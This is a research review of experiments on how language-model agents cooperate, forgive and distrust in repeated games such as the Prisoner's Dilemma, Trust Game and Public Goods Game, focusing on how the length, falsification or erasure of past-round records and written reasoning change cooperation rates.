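Forgiving some opponents is a mistake. Fontana and colleagues matched Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 with players that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Such a player never rewards cooperation or punishes defection, so an agent earns the most by defecting every time. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected in less than 30 percent of rounds. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30 percent of rounds unless its opponent always cooperated, and its play most resembled grim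 trigger. It therefore came closer to the best response than the other two models did. In the main games, the models saw only the last ten rounds. When Llama 2 saw the full log, it drifted back to complete cooperation even with an opponent that always defected.

A model that sees a long history can still notice when an opponent changes. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, models that saw all previous rounds adjusted within a few rounds after an opponent switched strategies mid-game.

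### How long suspicion lasts

A forgiveness rate describes only the next move, but Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, followed suspicion over a series of games in which agents pay to check each other's work. Four agents must assemble a password, and each knows only one of its four parts. In each round an agent can spend one coin to check another part, volunteer a complete password, or pass. The correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random.

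Three of the agents were copies of the same language model, and the fourth was a program whose errors Chen scheduled. Chen measured trust as the drop in checking compared with copies of the model that carried nothing over from earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game, excluding games in which the program gave a wrong answer.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Program always right | Program wrong in the first game only |
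|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models checked 60 to 85 percent less when the program proved reliable. After one early error, Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking about as much as a copy with no memory, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked no more than it did with a flawless program. Errors after a good start also reduced trust. When the program failed in games 4 and 5, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 checks per game instead of 1.3.

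The models also differed in whom they checked after an early error. GPT-5.1 raised the share of its checks aimed at the program from 7 to 48 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 3 to 28 percent. The two Claude models kept spreading their checks over the whole team, so they checked teammates that had made no error as much as they checked the program.

The models aimed a larger share of their checks at the program after two errors in a row than after two errors further apart. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share was 57 percent after errors in games 1 and 2, but only 24 percent after errors in games 1 and 5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 53 and 37 percent. The total number of checks hardly changed, so the clustering mainly affected where the models aimed them. After two early errors and six correct games in a row, Claude Opus 4.6 still aimed 55 percent of its checks at the program, and GPT-5.1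 aimed 82 percent.

These agents carried a running summary from game to game instead of a verbatim record, and Chen suggests that they could easily compress two adjacent errors into a general verdict that the program is unreliable. The program also gained nothing from its errors, so the experiment is closer to a study of incompetence than of betrayal. Chen ran only ten series for each schedule of errors and five with the reliable program.

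Checking more did not make the agents safer. In the series with errors, 44 percent of the Gemini 2.5 Flash agents and 84 percent of the GPT-5.1 agents survived. Almost all the Gemini 2.5 Flash deaths happened because nobody volunteered a password.

### Apologies and compensation

An agent that has defected can try to repair the relationship by apologizing. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Apology to Action* between August and October 2026, using GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told two copies of a model the outcome of a Prisoner's Dilemma round. Each copy decided whether to apologize and could send a message of up to 30 words. After seeing the other's decision, each chose its next move.

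In a second experiment, a copy that apologized could also compensate the other by taking over some of its penalty points. When only one copy had defected, the defector had 0 penalty points and its partner had 10, so a transfer of 5 would make them equal. The table covers only these cases, and its first two columns of figures come from the experiment without compensation.

| Model | Defector cooperates after apologizing | Wronged partner cooperates | Defectors who offered compensation | Both cooperate after compensation |
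|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 3% |

After a partner defected, copies of Claude Opus 4.8 forgave it by cooperating 76 percent of the time if it apologized and 46 percent of the time if it didn't. The apology may not have caused the difference, because defectors chose whether to apologize, and those that did were also more likely to cooperate. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologized after defecting, so there were too few cases without an apology to compare.

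Compensation had no consistent relation to whether cooperation recovered. Both copies of Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated after 56 percent of apologies without compensation, but after only 21 percent of those with it. Mistral Large 3 offered compensation every time, and the defector then cooperated in 18 of 30 cases, but the wronged copy did so only once. Compensation was also a weak test of whether the defector would make a sacrifice to show regret, because the experiment ended after the next move and the penalty points had no further effect.

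After mutual defection, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro returned to cooperation almost every time. Mistral Large 3 cooperated 49 percent of the time after apologizing and 94 percent of the time when it had not apologized. Some failures to cooperate may have come from confusion about the options. In one exchange, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed that both players cooperate by choosing the option that stood for defection.

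The prompts described at most two rounds, which the researchers had made up. The results therefore show how some of the more recent models respond to a fresh defection, but not whether they would forgive one in a log of hundreds of moves.

### A partner that betrays and then reforms

Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, simulated a much longer betrayal with an agent that is not a language model. An active inference agent assigns probabilities to things it cannot observe, updates them after each observation, and uses them to choose its plans. In each of 200 rounds, the agent picked one of four partners and invested up to 5 of its 10 points. It gained half a point per point invested if the partner cooperated and lost the whole investment if the partner defected.

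One partner began as a friendly type that cooperates about 95 percent of the time. In round 81 it became a hostile type that cooperates about 10 percent of the time, and in round 121 it changed back. Over the last 80 rounds, the agent chose this partner 53 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the agent's settings, compared with 25 percent for random choice. The agent never returned to this partner in at most 4 of the 20 runs for any setting. In the other runs, it returned after an average of 3.5 to 14.5 rounds, depending on the setting.

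Shah and Pashea studied a mechanism that tracks how well the agent can predict each partner and makes it act more decisively when its predictions are good. A version without this mechanism still returned to the reformed partner, choosing it 59 percent of the time. The agent more likely returns because it decides from its current beliefs about each partner, and its model allows a hostile partner to become friendly again. New cooperative moves can therefore outweigh old defections, and a complete log would change nothing unless the agent used it to choose.

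The agent's payoffs returned to between 99 and 106 percent of their level before the betrayal. This is weaker evidence that the relationship recovered, because the agent could also earn points from the other three partners.

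## Experiments that give language models longer records

Researchers can test whether a longer record makes a language model less forgiving by having the same model play the same game many times and changing only how many past rounds it sees. Two studies from 2026 did this. In both, some models cooperated much less when they saw more past rounds, but the effect depended heavily on the model and, in the larger study, on the game. Neither study reports how often a model cooperated right after a defection, so a lower cooperation rate could mean that models forgave less or that they defected more often without provocation.

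### Seven models and four games

Liu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Two or three copies of the same model played each game for up to 500 rounds, with windows of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers ran each combination three times, for a total of 756 games. They prompted the models to reason before each move and to maximize their total long-run payoff. The table shows the payoffs in points.

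| Game | Cooperative move | All cooperate | All defect | One player defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | 200 each | 100 each | 300 for the defector, 0 for the other |
| Public Goods Game (three players) | Put 1 point in a pool that grows by half and is shared equally | 1.5 each | 1 each | 2 for the defector, 1 for each of the others |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Claim 5, the highest of four possible claims | 5 each | 2 each, if both claim the minimum | 6 for claiming 4, 2 for claiming 5 |
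| Trust Game | Cooperate | 10 each | 4 each | 20 and 0 if the first player defects, 6 and 2 if the second does |

In the Trust Game, the first player doubles its points by defecting against a cooperator. The second player would get 6 points instead of 10 by doing the same, so it has a reason to defect only if it expects the first player to defect.

The next table shows the cooperation rate for some contrasting cases, in percent.

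| Model and game | 0 rounds visible | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47 | 99 | 92 | 36 | 23 | 12 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 36 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Trust Game | 0 | 100 | 51 | 47 | 33 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3 | 83 | 93 | 99 | 58 | 14 | 7 |
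| Mistral 7B, Trust Game | 15 | 22 | 38 | 40 | 39 | 38 | 35 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, showing the models just one past round greatly increased cooperation, to at least 99 percent for all seven. But GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92.1 percent with two rounds visible to 20.6 percent with 80. Its average payoff dropped from 189 to 114 points per round, not much more than the 100 points for permanent mutual defection.

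In all 18 of the settings that Liu and colleagues call "memory cursed", models cooperated less with a window of 80 rounds than with a window of two. Cooperation fell by at least 21 percentage points in 15 of these settings and by 3 to 12 points in the other three, which all involved Mistral 7B. The effect depended on the game as well as the model. Longer windows reduced cooperation for two of the seven models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, five in the Public Goods Game, five in the Traveler's Dilemma and six in the Trust Game.

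### What the unaffected settings test

Liu and colleagues say the other ten settings were "memory immune", with cooperation at 95 percent or more at every window length. This is roughly true for windows of at least one round. The exceptions are Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which dipped to 90.2 percent in the Trust Game with a ten-round window, and Llama 4 Scout, which cooperated 0.4 percent of the time in the Traveler's Dilemma with a one-round window.

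Most of the models called "immune" saw very few defections, although the word suggests that they saw defections and forgave them. Five of the ten settings are in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In three of those, the copies averaged exactly 200 points at every window of one round or more, so neither copy ever defected. In the other two, defections were extremely rare. These five settings show that a long list of cooperative moves does no harm, which is a much weaker result than showing that the models forgive defections.

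The same point affects how to read the traces in which models mentioned defection but kept cooperating. If nobody has defected, a model that mentions defection must be considering a possible defection. In one such trace from the Traveler's Dilemma, Llama 4 Scout works out that it could earn 6 points by claiming 4, then decides against it because the other player would retaliate.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B provides better evidence of forgiveness. In the Public Goods Game, 2 to 3 percent of its moves were defections at most window lengths, yet cooperation never fell below 97 percent. Its reasoning resembled the majority rule in a trace from round 81, with 80 rounds in view. It wrote that one or two players had sometimes deviated but that players cooperated most of the time, and it cooperated.

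### When a lower rate is not a collapse

In the Traveler's Dilemma, only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate fell from 88.9 percent to 8.0 percent, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97 points. The two copies had apparently settled on claiming 4 each, one step below the best outcome. Llama 4 Scout's cooperation rate of 0.4 percent has the same explanation, since its copies averaged 4.00 points. GPT-OSS-20B did collapse, with an average payoff of 2.17 points at the longest window.

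The record length stated in the prompt may itself affect behavior. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 2.7 percent of the time when it could see no past rounds, but never defected when it could see one. Neither condition has any history to show in round 1, so the two prompts differ there only in the sentence that tells the model how many rounds it can see, and perhaps in how they display an empty list. Something in that wording must have changed Gemma's first move. The main experiment always changed the stated number and the record together, so it cannot show how much of the later decline has the same cause.

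### How one defection can fill a record

Liu and colleagues propose that one defection provokes retaliation, which fills the record and provokes more retaliation. This is a form of the punishment trap from the simulations. They do not describe adding errors deliberately, but the models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different moves, including a first defection.

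The trap may also have a cause specific to language models. These models are trained to continue text, so a prompt that lists the same move 80 times may make them more likely to repeat that move, regardless of any reasoning about the partner.

Some of the traces fit this account. In round 48 of a Public Goods Game, with 20 rounds in view, GPT-OSS-20B decides to "Stick to A1 as long as opponents stay on A1", where A1 means defecting. It will cooperate only after both other players have cooperated together. If all three copies of the model follow this rule, none will ever cooperate first. In round 500 of another game, with 80 rounds in view, the model's entire reasoning is a copy of the entry for round 499, followed by the decision to defect.

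But these traces don't show that the length of the record caused the problem. A player that waits for the others to cooperate needs to see only the latest round. The traces of models trying to make peace also come from early in the game, usually rounds 1 to 3, while those of models still in conflict come from rounds 48, 256 and 500. The difference may be due to how long the conflict had lasted.

The differences between runs are better evidence that defection reinforces itself. In three runs of the Traveler's Dilemma with 40 rounds in view, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in 34.2 percent of its moves, with a standard deviation of 46.6 percentage points. These figures fit one game of almost complete cooperation and two with almost none. The model, prompt and window were the same each time, so chance moves early in the game probably decided the outcome. In the Public Goods Game, the standard deviation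 for Llama 4 Scout grew from 0.2 points with two rounds in view to 24 with 80.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated in 35 percent of its moves in the Traveler's Dilemma with ten rounds in view, 62 percent with 20 and 10 percent with 40. Because outcomes vary this much and there were only three runs, the averages for single window lengths are less reliable than the overall decline. Liu and colleagues tested the cause more directly by replacing parts of the record, pairing copies with different windows, removing the reasoning step and fine-tuning one model.

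### Less talk of cooperation

If long records made models vengeful, their reasoning should mention betrayal and punishment more often. Liu and colleagues counted suspicious and cooperative words in more than 378,000 reasoning traces. The suspicious words included "betray", "retaliate", "risk" and "distrust", and the cooperative ones included "trust", "mutual", "fair" and "forgive". The table gives the number of each per 1,000 words for the five models they report, with all four games combined.

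| Model | Suspicious words, 2 rounds visible | Suspicious words, 80 rounds | Cooperative words, 2 rounds | Cooperative words, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.2 | 10.7 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5 | 12.3 | 30.4 | 28.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.5 | 16.9 | 23.8 | 19.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 | 9.4 | 16.8 | 10.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.4 | 12.9 | 35.6 | 15.3 |

Suspicious language hardly changed, falling slightly in four of the five models. Cooperative language fell in all five, by 57 percent in GPT-OSS-20B. The models' reasoning therefore looks more like a shift away from cooperation than a growing grudge.

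The loss of cooperative language may have resulted from the breakdown in cooperation instead of causing it, and the counts can't establish which came first. They cover whole games, including the long stretches after the breakdown, and a model that has been defecting for 300 rounds is unlikely to write about mutual benefit.

A second count has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues compared forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "long-term", with terms about risk and past patterns. When the models could see 80 rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50 percent of the total in the unaffected settings and 34 percent in the others. However, the forward-looking list includes "mutual cooperat" and "maintain cooperat", which would match many descriptions of a game that is going well. The opposing list includes "consistently", which Llama 4 Scout used to describe 80 rounds of uninterrupted cooperation.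 The measure therefore partly reflects whether the players were cooperating.

### A population that can walk away

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, studied much shorter records in a much larger group. They placed 100 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a square plane 500 units wide whose opposite edges connect. At each of 500 steps, every agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma with all agents within 50 units, then chose its next move and could travel up to 20 units. Closer neighbors had a larger effect on an agent's score.

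The payoffs were 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting against a cooperator and −2 for cooperating with a defector. Each agent saw its neighbors' positions and current moves. It also saw the results of its last one, two or three encounters with each neighbor, or no past results at all. The researchers gave every agent random scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, and told it to maximize its cumulative payoff. The table shows averages over ten trials.

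| Past encounters visible | Cooperation rate | Average number of neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 2.5 |

Agents with no history gathered in large, stable groups of cooperators. When they could see one past encounter, groups kept forming and breaking up. When they could see three, the population scattered into isolated defectors. If the 100 agents had been placed at random, each would have had about three neighbors, so the agents with the longest history stayed slightly farther apart than they would have by chance.

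Unlike the players in the other study, these agents could respond to a defection by leaving. Under these payoffs, leaving often makes sense, because an agent with no neighbors scores 0 and two defectors who stay together lose points. Leaving also ends any chance of reconciliation. Some of the fall in cooperation may therefore come from agents avoiding each other after a bad encounter rather than staying and retaliating.

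The assigned personalities account for part of the result. In three trials without them, agents that saw three past encounters cooperated at a rate of 0.509, compared with 0.078 for agents with personalities. Among agents that had personalities and saw one past encounter, cooperation was higher in those with higher agreeableness scores (a correlation of 0.55) and lower in those with higher neuroticism scores (−0.23). In the paper's example of a trait combining with a memory, an agent with a high neuroticism score sees that a neighbor has just exploited it, writes that it is anxious about being exploited, and decides to defect and move away.

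Other models are also very sensitive to how a prompt words a persona. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.2 play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The copies cooperated in 98.2 percent of their moves when the prompt described their persona plainly and in 23.0 percent when it described the same persona more vividly. Showing the history as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics, changed cooperation by at most 6.2 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the largest differences were 77.7 points for the wording of the persona and 2.7 for the format of the history. Persona wording can therefore change cooperation by almost as much as the history did in the moving population. Ye and colleagues did not vary the length of the history in this game, so length may still matter.

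### The Gemma reversal

The first version of the paper by Hishiki and colleagues also reported the opposite trend for Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. Its cooperation rate rose from 0.279 with no history to 0.564, 0.630 and 0.766 with one, two and three past encounters. The revised version omits these results until the researchers have validated them.

The results call for some caution because Gemma's agents had about 24 neighbors each even with no history, when most of them were defecting. If an agent's neighbors cooperate as rarely as the whole population did, it loses points whether it cooperates or defects, so it would do better alone. Agents that keep such neighbors are probably not paying much attention to their payoffs.

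A similar rise from no history to one encounter appeared in the larger study. The related Gemma 3 12B almost always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma with no history, but always cooperated with a record of one round. With longer windows, its cooperation stayed at 100 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma but fell in the other three games.

To look for an explanation, Hishiki and colleagues took the sentences in the agents' reasoning that referred to the past and used an automatic classifier to score their tone from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). As the history grew from zero to three encounters, Gemini's average fell from about 0.85 to −0.45, while Gemma's started at about −0.65 and rose partway toward neutral. Both trends were already present, though weaker, in the first 30 steps, before cooperation had settled at its final level. But Gemma's sentences in those first steps were negative even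 with the longest history, the condition in which it went on to cooperate most, so tone is a poor guide to whether a model will cooperate.

The researchers suggest that simulations disagree about memory because agents interpret the past differently, and that safety and helpfulness training may be one reason they do. This argument relies on the contrast between Gemini and Gemma, so it is only as strong as the Gemma result. *Coopshift* (2026) provides a larger comparison, covering seven model families at three stages of training. According to its title, post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, "amplifies the memory curse".

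### Short windows and forgetful partners

Neither study tested short memory under difficult conditions, so these results don't establish that an agent should remember only a few rounds. The models mostly played copies of themselves, so a generous model usually met another generous model, and no partner was trying to take advantage of the short window. By contrast, in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues paired models with a program that always defects and found that cutting the visible record to three or seven rounds did not restore cooperation.

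Both studies also gave models a window of recent rounds rather than a record that fades with age. A two-round window removes a partner's long history of cooperation as completely as it removes an old defection. A fading record could keep some of that history while reducing the influence of old defections, but these experiments don't show whether a language model would use it that way.

The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The newer ones in the experiment by Ye and colleagues also responded differently to the same changes in a prompt, so there is little basis for predicting how a current model would respond to a longer window.

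### Three encounters or tens of rounds

The two studies seem to disagree about how much memory is too much. Cooperation almost disappeared among Gemini agents that could see three past encounters, while some models in the other study still cooperated well when they could see ten or 20 rounds. But Hishiki and colleagues tested no more than three encounters, and most of the decline in cooperation they found came when the first encounter was added to the record.

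Much of the decline that Liu and colleagues measured occurred at the short end of their range of 0 to 80 rounds. GPT-OSS-20B lost most of its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when its window grew from three rounds to five. In 10 of the 15 settings with large drops, a window of ten rounds or fewer produced at least half of the total drop between two rounds and 80. The other settings needed longer windows, including GPT-OSS-120B in the Traveler's Dilemma, which reached the halfway point between 20 and 40 rounds.

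The studies also count memory differently. One counts encounters separately for each neighbor, so an agent that remembers three encounters and has 17 neighbors can have 51 entries in its prompt. Even an agent with no history sees what its neighbors are doing now, whereas a player with a window of zero knows nothing about its partner's behavior.

The agents in the moving population also had more defections to remember. Half of them began as defectors, and the revised version of the paper adds that 3 percent of moves flip at random. If an agent has 17 neighbors that all intend to cooperate, the chance that at least one of their current moves looks like a defection is 1 − 0.97¹⁷, or about 40 percent. If the agent also sees the last three encounters with each neighbor, it sees 68 moves, and the chance rises to about 87 percent. An agent that reacts badly to any defection would then usually find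 one. The copies in the other study had no added noise, and many pairs never produced a defection.

The instructions also differed. Liu and colleagues told their models that another round was 99 percent likely and that the partner would see their moves, while the Gemini agents were told only to maximize their cumulative payoff. *Coopshift* found that the effect of mentioning future rounds depends on the game. Similar instructions raised cooperation in a game about a shared resource, lowered claims in the Traveler's Dilemma and made little difference on average in a public-goods game.

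Any of these differences, or the choice of model, could move the point at which memory becomes harmful. The two studies share no model, so their results cannot separate the effect of Gemini 2.0 Flash from the effect of the crowd, the noise and the harsher payoffs.

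## Experiments that alter or erase the record

Lengthening a record makes the prompt longer, raises the number of visible rounds the prompt mentions, and usually adds defections to the list. To find out which of these changes lowers cooperation, Liu and colleagues ran further experiments on some of the same models. Monoli and colleagues cut or cleaned the record mid-game.

### Invented rounds of cooperation

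Liu and colleagues first falsified the record that five models saw while playing the Trust Game. Of the 80 past rounds shown, only the most recent were real. The researchers invented the rest, in which both players always cooperated. The table gives cooperation rates in percent. Its first and last columns of figures come from the main experiment, which used only real rounds.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 60 invented, 20 real | 78 invented, 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
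|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 25 | 84 | 51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 18 | 36 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 54 | 97 | 51 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2 | 46 | 88 | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 30 | 45 | 38 |

With 78 invented rounds, cooperation rose in every model, by 11 percentage points in Mistral 7B and by more than 90 in Llama 3.3. The prompt was as long as before, so its length alone can't explain why cooperation is so low with 80 real rounds.

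This doesn't show that forgetting restores cooperation. The models could no longer see old defections, but they also saw false evidence that their partner had cooperated 78 times. Any agent that judges its partner by a long record would treat such a partner better. An agent following the majority rule, for example, would cooperate in every round without having forgiven anything.

The last column helps separate the two effects. Llama 3.3 cooperated 7 percent of the time when it saw 80 real rounds, 51 percent when it saw only the last two, and 97 percent when 78 invented rounds came before those two. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from removing the old rounds and half from adding the invented ones. The split was similar for Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B, but about three quarters of GPT-OSS-20B's improvement came from the shorter window. These shares are approximate, because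 a plain two-round window also shortens the prompt and changes the number of rounds the prompt mentions.

With 60 invented rounds, a player following the majority rule would still cooperate every time, but the models cooperated only 18 to 54 percent of the time. They may have given recent rounds more weight than old ones, or given a few defections more weight than many cooperative moves. The real rounds always came last, so the results fit either explanation.

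The Traveler's Dilemma provides the clearest case for forgetting. GPT-OSS-20B chose the highest claim 3 percent of the time with 80 real rounds in view and 42 percent with only two in view. Adding 78 invented rounds of cooperation to the two real ones left the rate at 42 percent, so the invented rounds had no effect beyond hiding the real record. In another version, the researchers drew the invented rounds from the actual mix of claims and pushed each claim to the highest or lowest value, and the rate fell back to 3 percent. For this model, seeing past defections was enough to suppress cooperation. The other four models reacted less, and both Llama models cooperated almost 100 percent of the time with either kind of invented record.

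### Short and long windows in the same game

Liu and colleagues also had agents with a two-round window play against copies of the same model with an 80-round window. In the Trust Game, the short-window agent cooperated more than its partner in all five models, by 10 to 28 percentage points. The researchers call the short-window agents "forgivers" and describe short memory as "a robust functional forgiveness mechanism". But an agent that keeps cooperating when its partner doesn't may simply be losing points.

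The three-player Public Goods Game makes this easy to check. Each contribution costs the contributor 1 point and returns half a point to every player. If an agent contributes at rate *x* and the others at rates *y* and *z*, its average payoff is

1 − *x* + (*x* + *y* + *z*)/2.

The table applies this formula to groups in which one short-window agent played with two long-window agents.

| Model | Short-window agent contributes | Long-window agents contribute | Short-window agent's payoff | Each long-window agent's payoff |
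|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64% | 59% | 1.27 | 1.32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38% | 5% | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91% | 90% | 1.44 | 1.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 49% | 1.14 | 1.35 |

The short-window copy of GPT-OSS-20B earned less than it would have in a group where nobody contributed, while its partners earned more. By these payoffs, its partners exploited it, though Liu and colleagues present the case as an example of resilience. Mistral's short-window agent also earned less than its partners, but more than the 1 point an agent gets when nobody contributes. In the other three models, the differences were small or absent.

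A short window can therefore help a group but hurt the agent that has it. Three short-window copies of GPT-OSS-20B averaged 1.24 points each, compared with 1.11 for three long-window copies, but in the mixed group the short-window copy scored lowest.

In the Trust Game, Llama 4 Scout is the only model whose cooperation rates are enough to show which agent earned more. Its short-window agent cooperated 32 percent of the time and the partner 4 percent. Whatever the overlap between their cooperative moves, the short-window agent earned at most 4.03 points a round, about what it would get from constant mutual defection, and the partner earned at least 4.48. The short-window agent was always the first player, whose payoffs differ from the second player's, so the roles may explain some of the gap in cooperation.

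Liu and colleagues also argue that a single long-memory agent spreads distrust through a group. Results from two models fit this claim well. When one of three short-window copies got a long window, contributions fell from 47 to 28 percent in GPT-OSS-20B and from 76 to 62 percent in Mistral 7B, but rose from 83 to 89 percent in Llama 4 Scout. Results for the same setup also varied a good deal between experiments. Three long-window copies of GPT-OSS-20B contributed 21 percent of the time in this experiment and 5 percent in the main one.

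### Removing the written reasoning

In another version of the main experiment, the models had to output only their move. With 80 rounds in view, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and game, lower in four and equal in seven. Llama 3.3's cooperation rate in the Trust Game was 100 percent without reasoning and 7 percent with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can amplify the harm done by a long record.

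Reasoning also lowers cooperation when there is no record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with no history visible, all seven models cooperated less when they reasoned, and Gemma 3 12B's cooperation rate dropped from 99.9 to 2.7 percent. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found the same in a single-round public-goods game, where there was no past defection to retaliate against. GPT-4o cooperated 96 percent of the time when it answered directly, and asking it to reconsider its first decision made it 57.7 percent less likely to cooperate.

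In the 18 settings where longer windows reduced cooperation, how much larger the drop was with reasoning depended on the model. For GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, cooperation fell by an average of 59 percentage points with reasoning and 57 without when the window grew from two rounds to 80. For the other five models, it fell by 32 points with reasoning and 8 without. OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer, so an instruction to output only the move may have hidden their reasoning without preventing it.

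Even where the fall disappeared, the models had not necessarily become forgiving, because a model that always makes the same move responds to neither its partner's cooperation nor its defections. Without reasoning, Gemma 3 12B never contributed in the Public Goods Game at eight of the nine window lengths, and it almost always made the highest claim in the Traveler's Dilemma at eight of nine.

### Training a model to look ahead

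The reasoning traces of models that kept cooperating contained more forward-looking language. To test whether such reasoning causes cooperation, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 1,751 traces from the Public Goods Game. They selected the traces using a second language model, which scored how forward-looking each one was. With 80 rounds in view, the trained model's cooperation rate rose from 50 to 99.9 percent in the Public Goods Game, from 85 to 100 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 35 to 100 percent in the Trust Game and from 17 to 96 percent in the Traveler's Dilemma.

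The record was as long as before, so training changed only how the model responded to it. A designer may therefore be able to restore cooperation without making the agent forget anything.

The model may have learned just to cooperate, rather than to reason in a forward-looking way. The researchers selected traces for their style of reasoning, not for the move, but 98 percent of the forward-looking traces ended in cooperation. In the Trust Game, the cooperative option also has the same label as in the training game. The Traveler's Dilemma is a better test because there the same label stands for the lowest claim, which is the uncooperative choice. The model's improvement in this game suggests that it learned more than a label, although 12 to 25 percent of games still collapsed into low claims at three window lengths.

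The trained model played only copies of itself. An agent that always cooperates would have achieved the same near-perfect cooperation rates, but it would earn nothing against a constant defector in this Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a test against such an opponent, the experiment can't distinguish a patient reciprocator from an agent that any opponent can exploit.

### Erasing the record of a constant defector

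Monoli and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the conventional payoffs, against a program that always defects. After 14 rounds, the researchers removed the opponent's defections from the history, cut the history to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged. Half of the agents had seen no history from the start, so there was nothing to remove. The table shows the change in cooperation, in percentage points, between the first 14 rounds and the last six.

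| What happened to the history | All agents | Agents that saw the history | Agents that saw none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | −5.36 | −10.02 | −0.69 |
| Opponent's defections removed | −5.06 | −4.17 | −5.95 |
| Only the last three rounds kept | −4.37 | −7.04 | −1.69 |
| Only the last seven rounds kept | −7.04 | −9.23 | −4.86 |

Cooperation fell by 5.46 points overall, and Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing evidence of defection deepens the collapse. The control group rules this out, since its cooperation fell by almost the same amount with the history intact. Among agents that saw the history, cooperation fell the most in the control group. The last column gives an idea of the noise, because the four conditions were the same for agents without a history, yet their results differ by as much as 5.26 points.

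Most of the fall in cooperation among agents with a history comes from their opening move. They all cooperated in the first round, before the opponent had acted, which raised their average for the first 14 rounds. Excluding that round, they cooperated about 10 percent of the time before the change and 9 percent afterwards. Every move after the first followed a defection by the opponent, so these figures are also their forgiveness rates.

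The opponent always defected, which limits what erasure could achieve. A shorter window still contained only defections, so two of the three changes just gave the agent less of the same evidence. Cooperating again would also have been a mistake, because it earns 0 points instead of 1. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 4 percent of the first 14 rounds and never afterwards, which is close to the best possible play. The experiment can't show whether erasure helps an agent resume cooperation with a willing partner.

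### Grudges in the agent's own notes

Cooperation fell by 8.26 points among agents that wrote reflections, which stayed in their prompts for later rounds, and by 2.65 points among agents that wrote none. Monoli and colleagues changed the history of moves but not the reflections, so an agent could lose the log of defections and still read its own conclusion that "the opponent has defected consistently, so I must protect myself by defecting".

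The gap was widest when the researchers removed the opponent's defections from the log. Agents with reflections lost 9.33 points there and those without lost 0.79, which is consistent with the notes preserving a grudge. But the control group, where the log and the notes still matched, also had a gap of 4.96 points. Only the additional 3.58 points could come from notes that kept what the log had lost, and a difference of that size could easily be chance. Writing reflections may also reduce cooperation for other reasons, as it did in Li and Shirado's game without a history.

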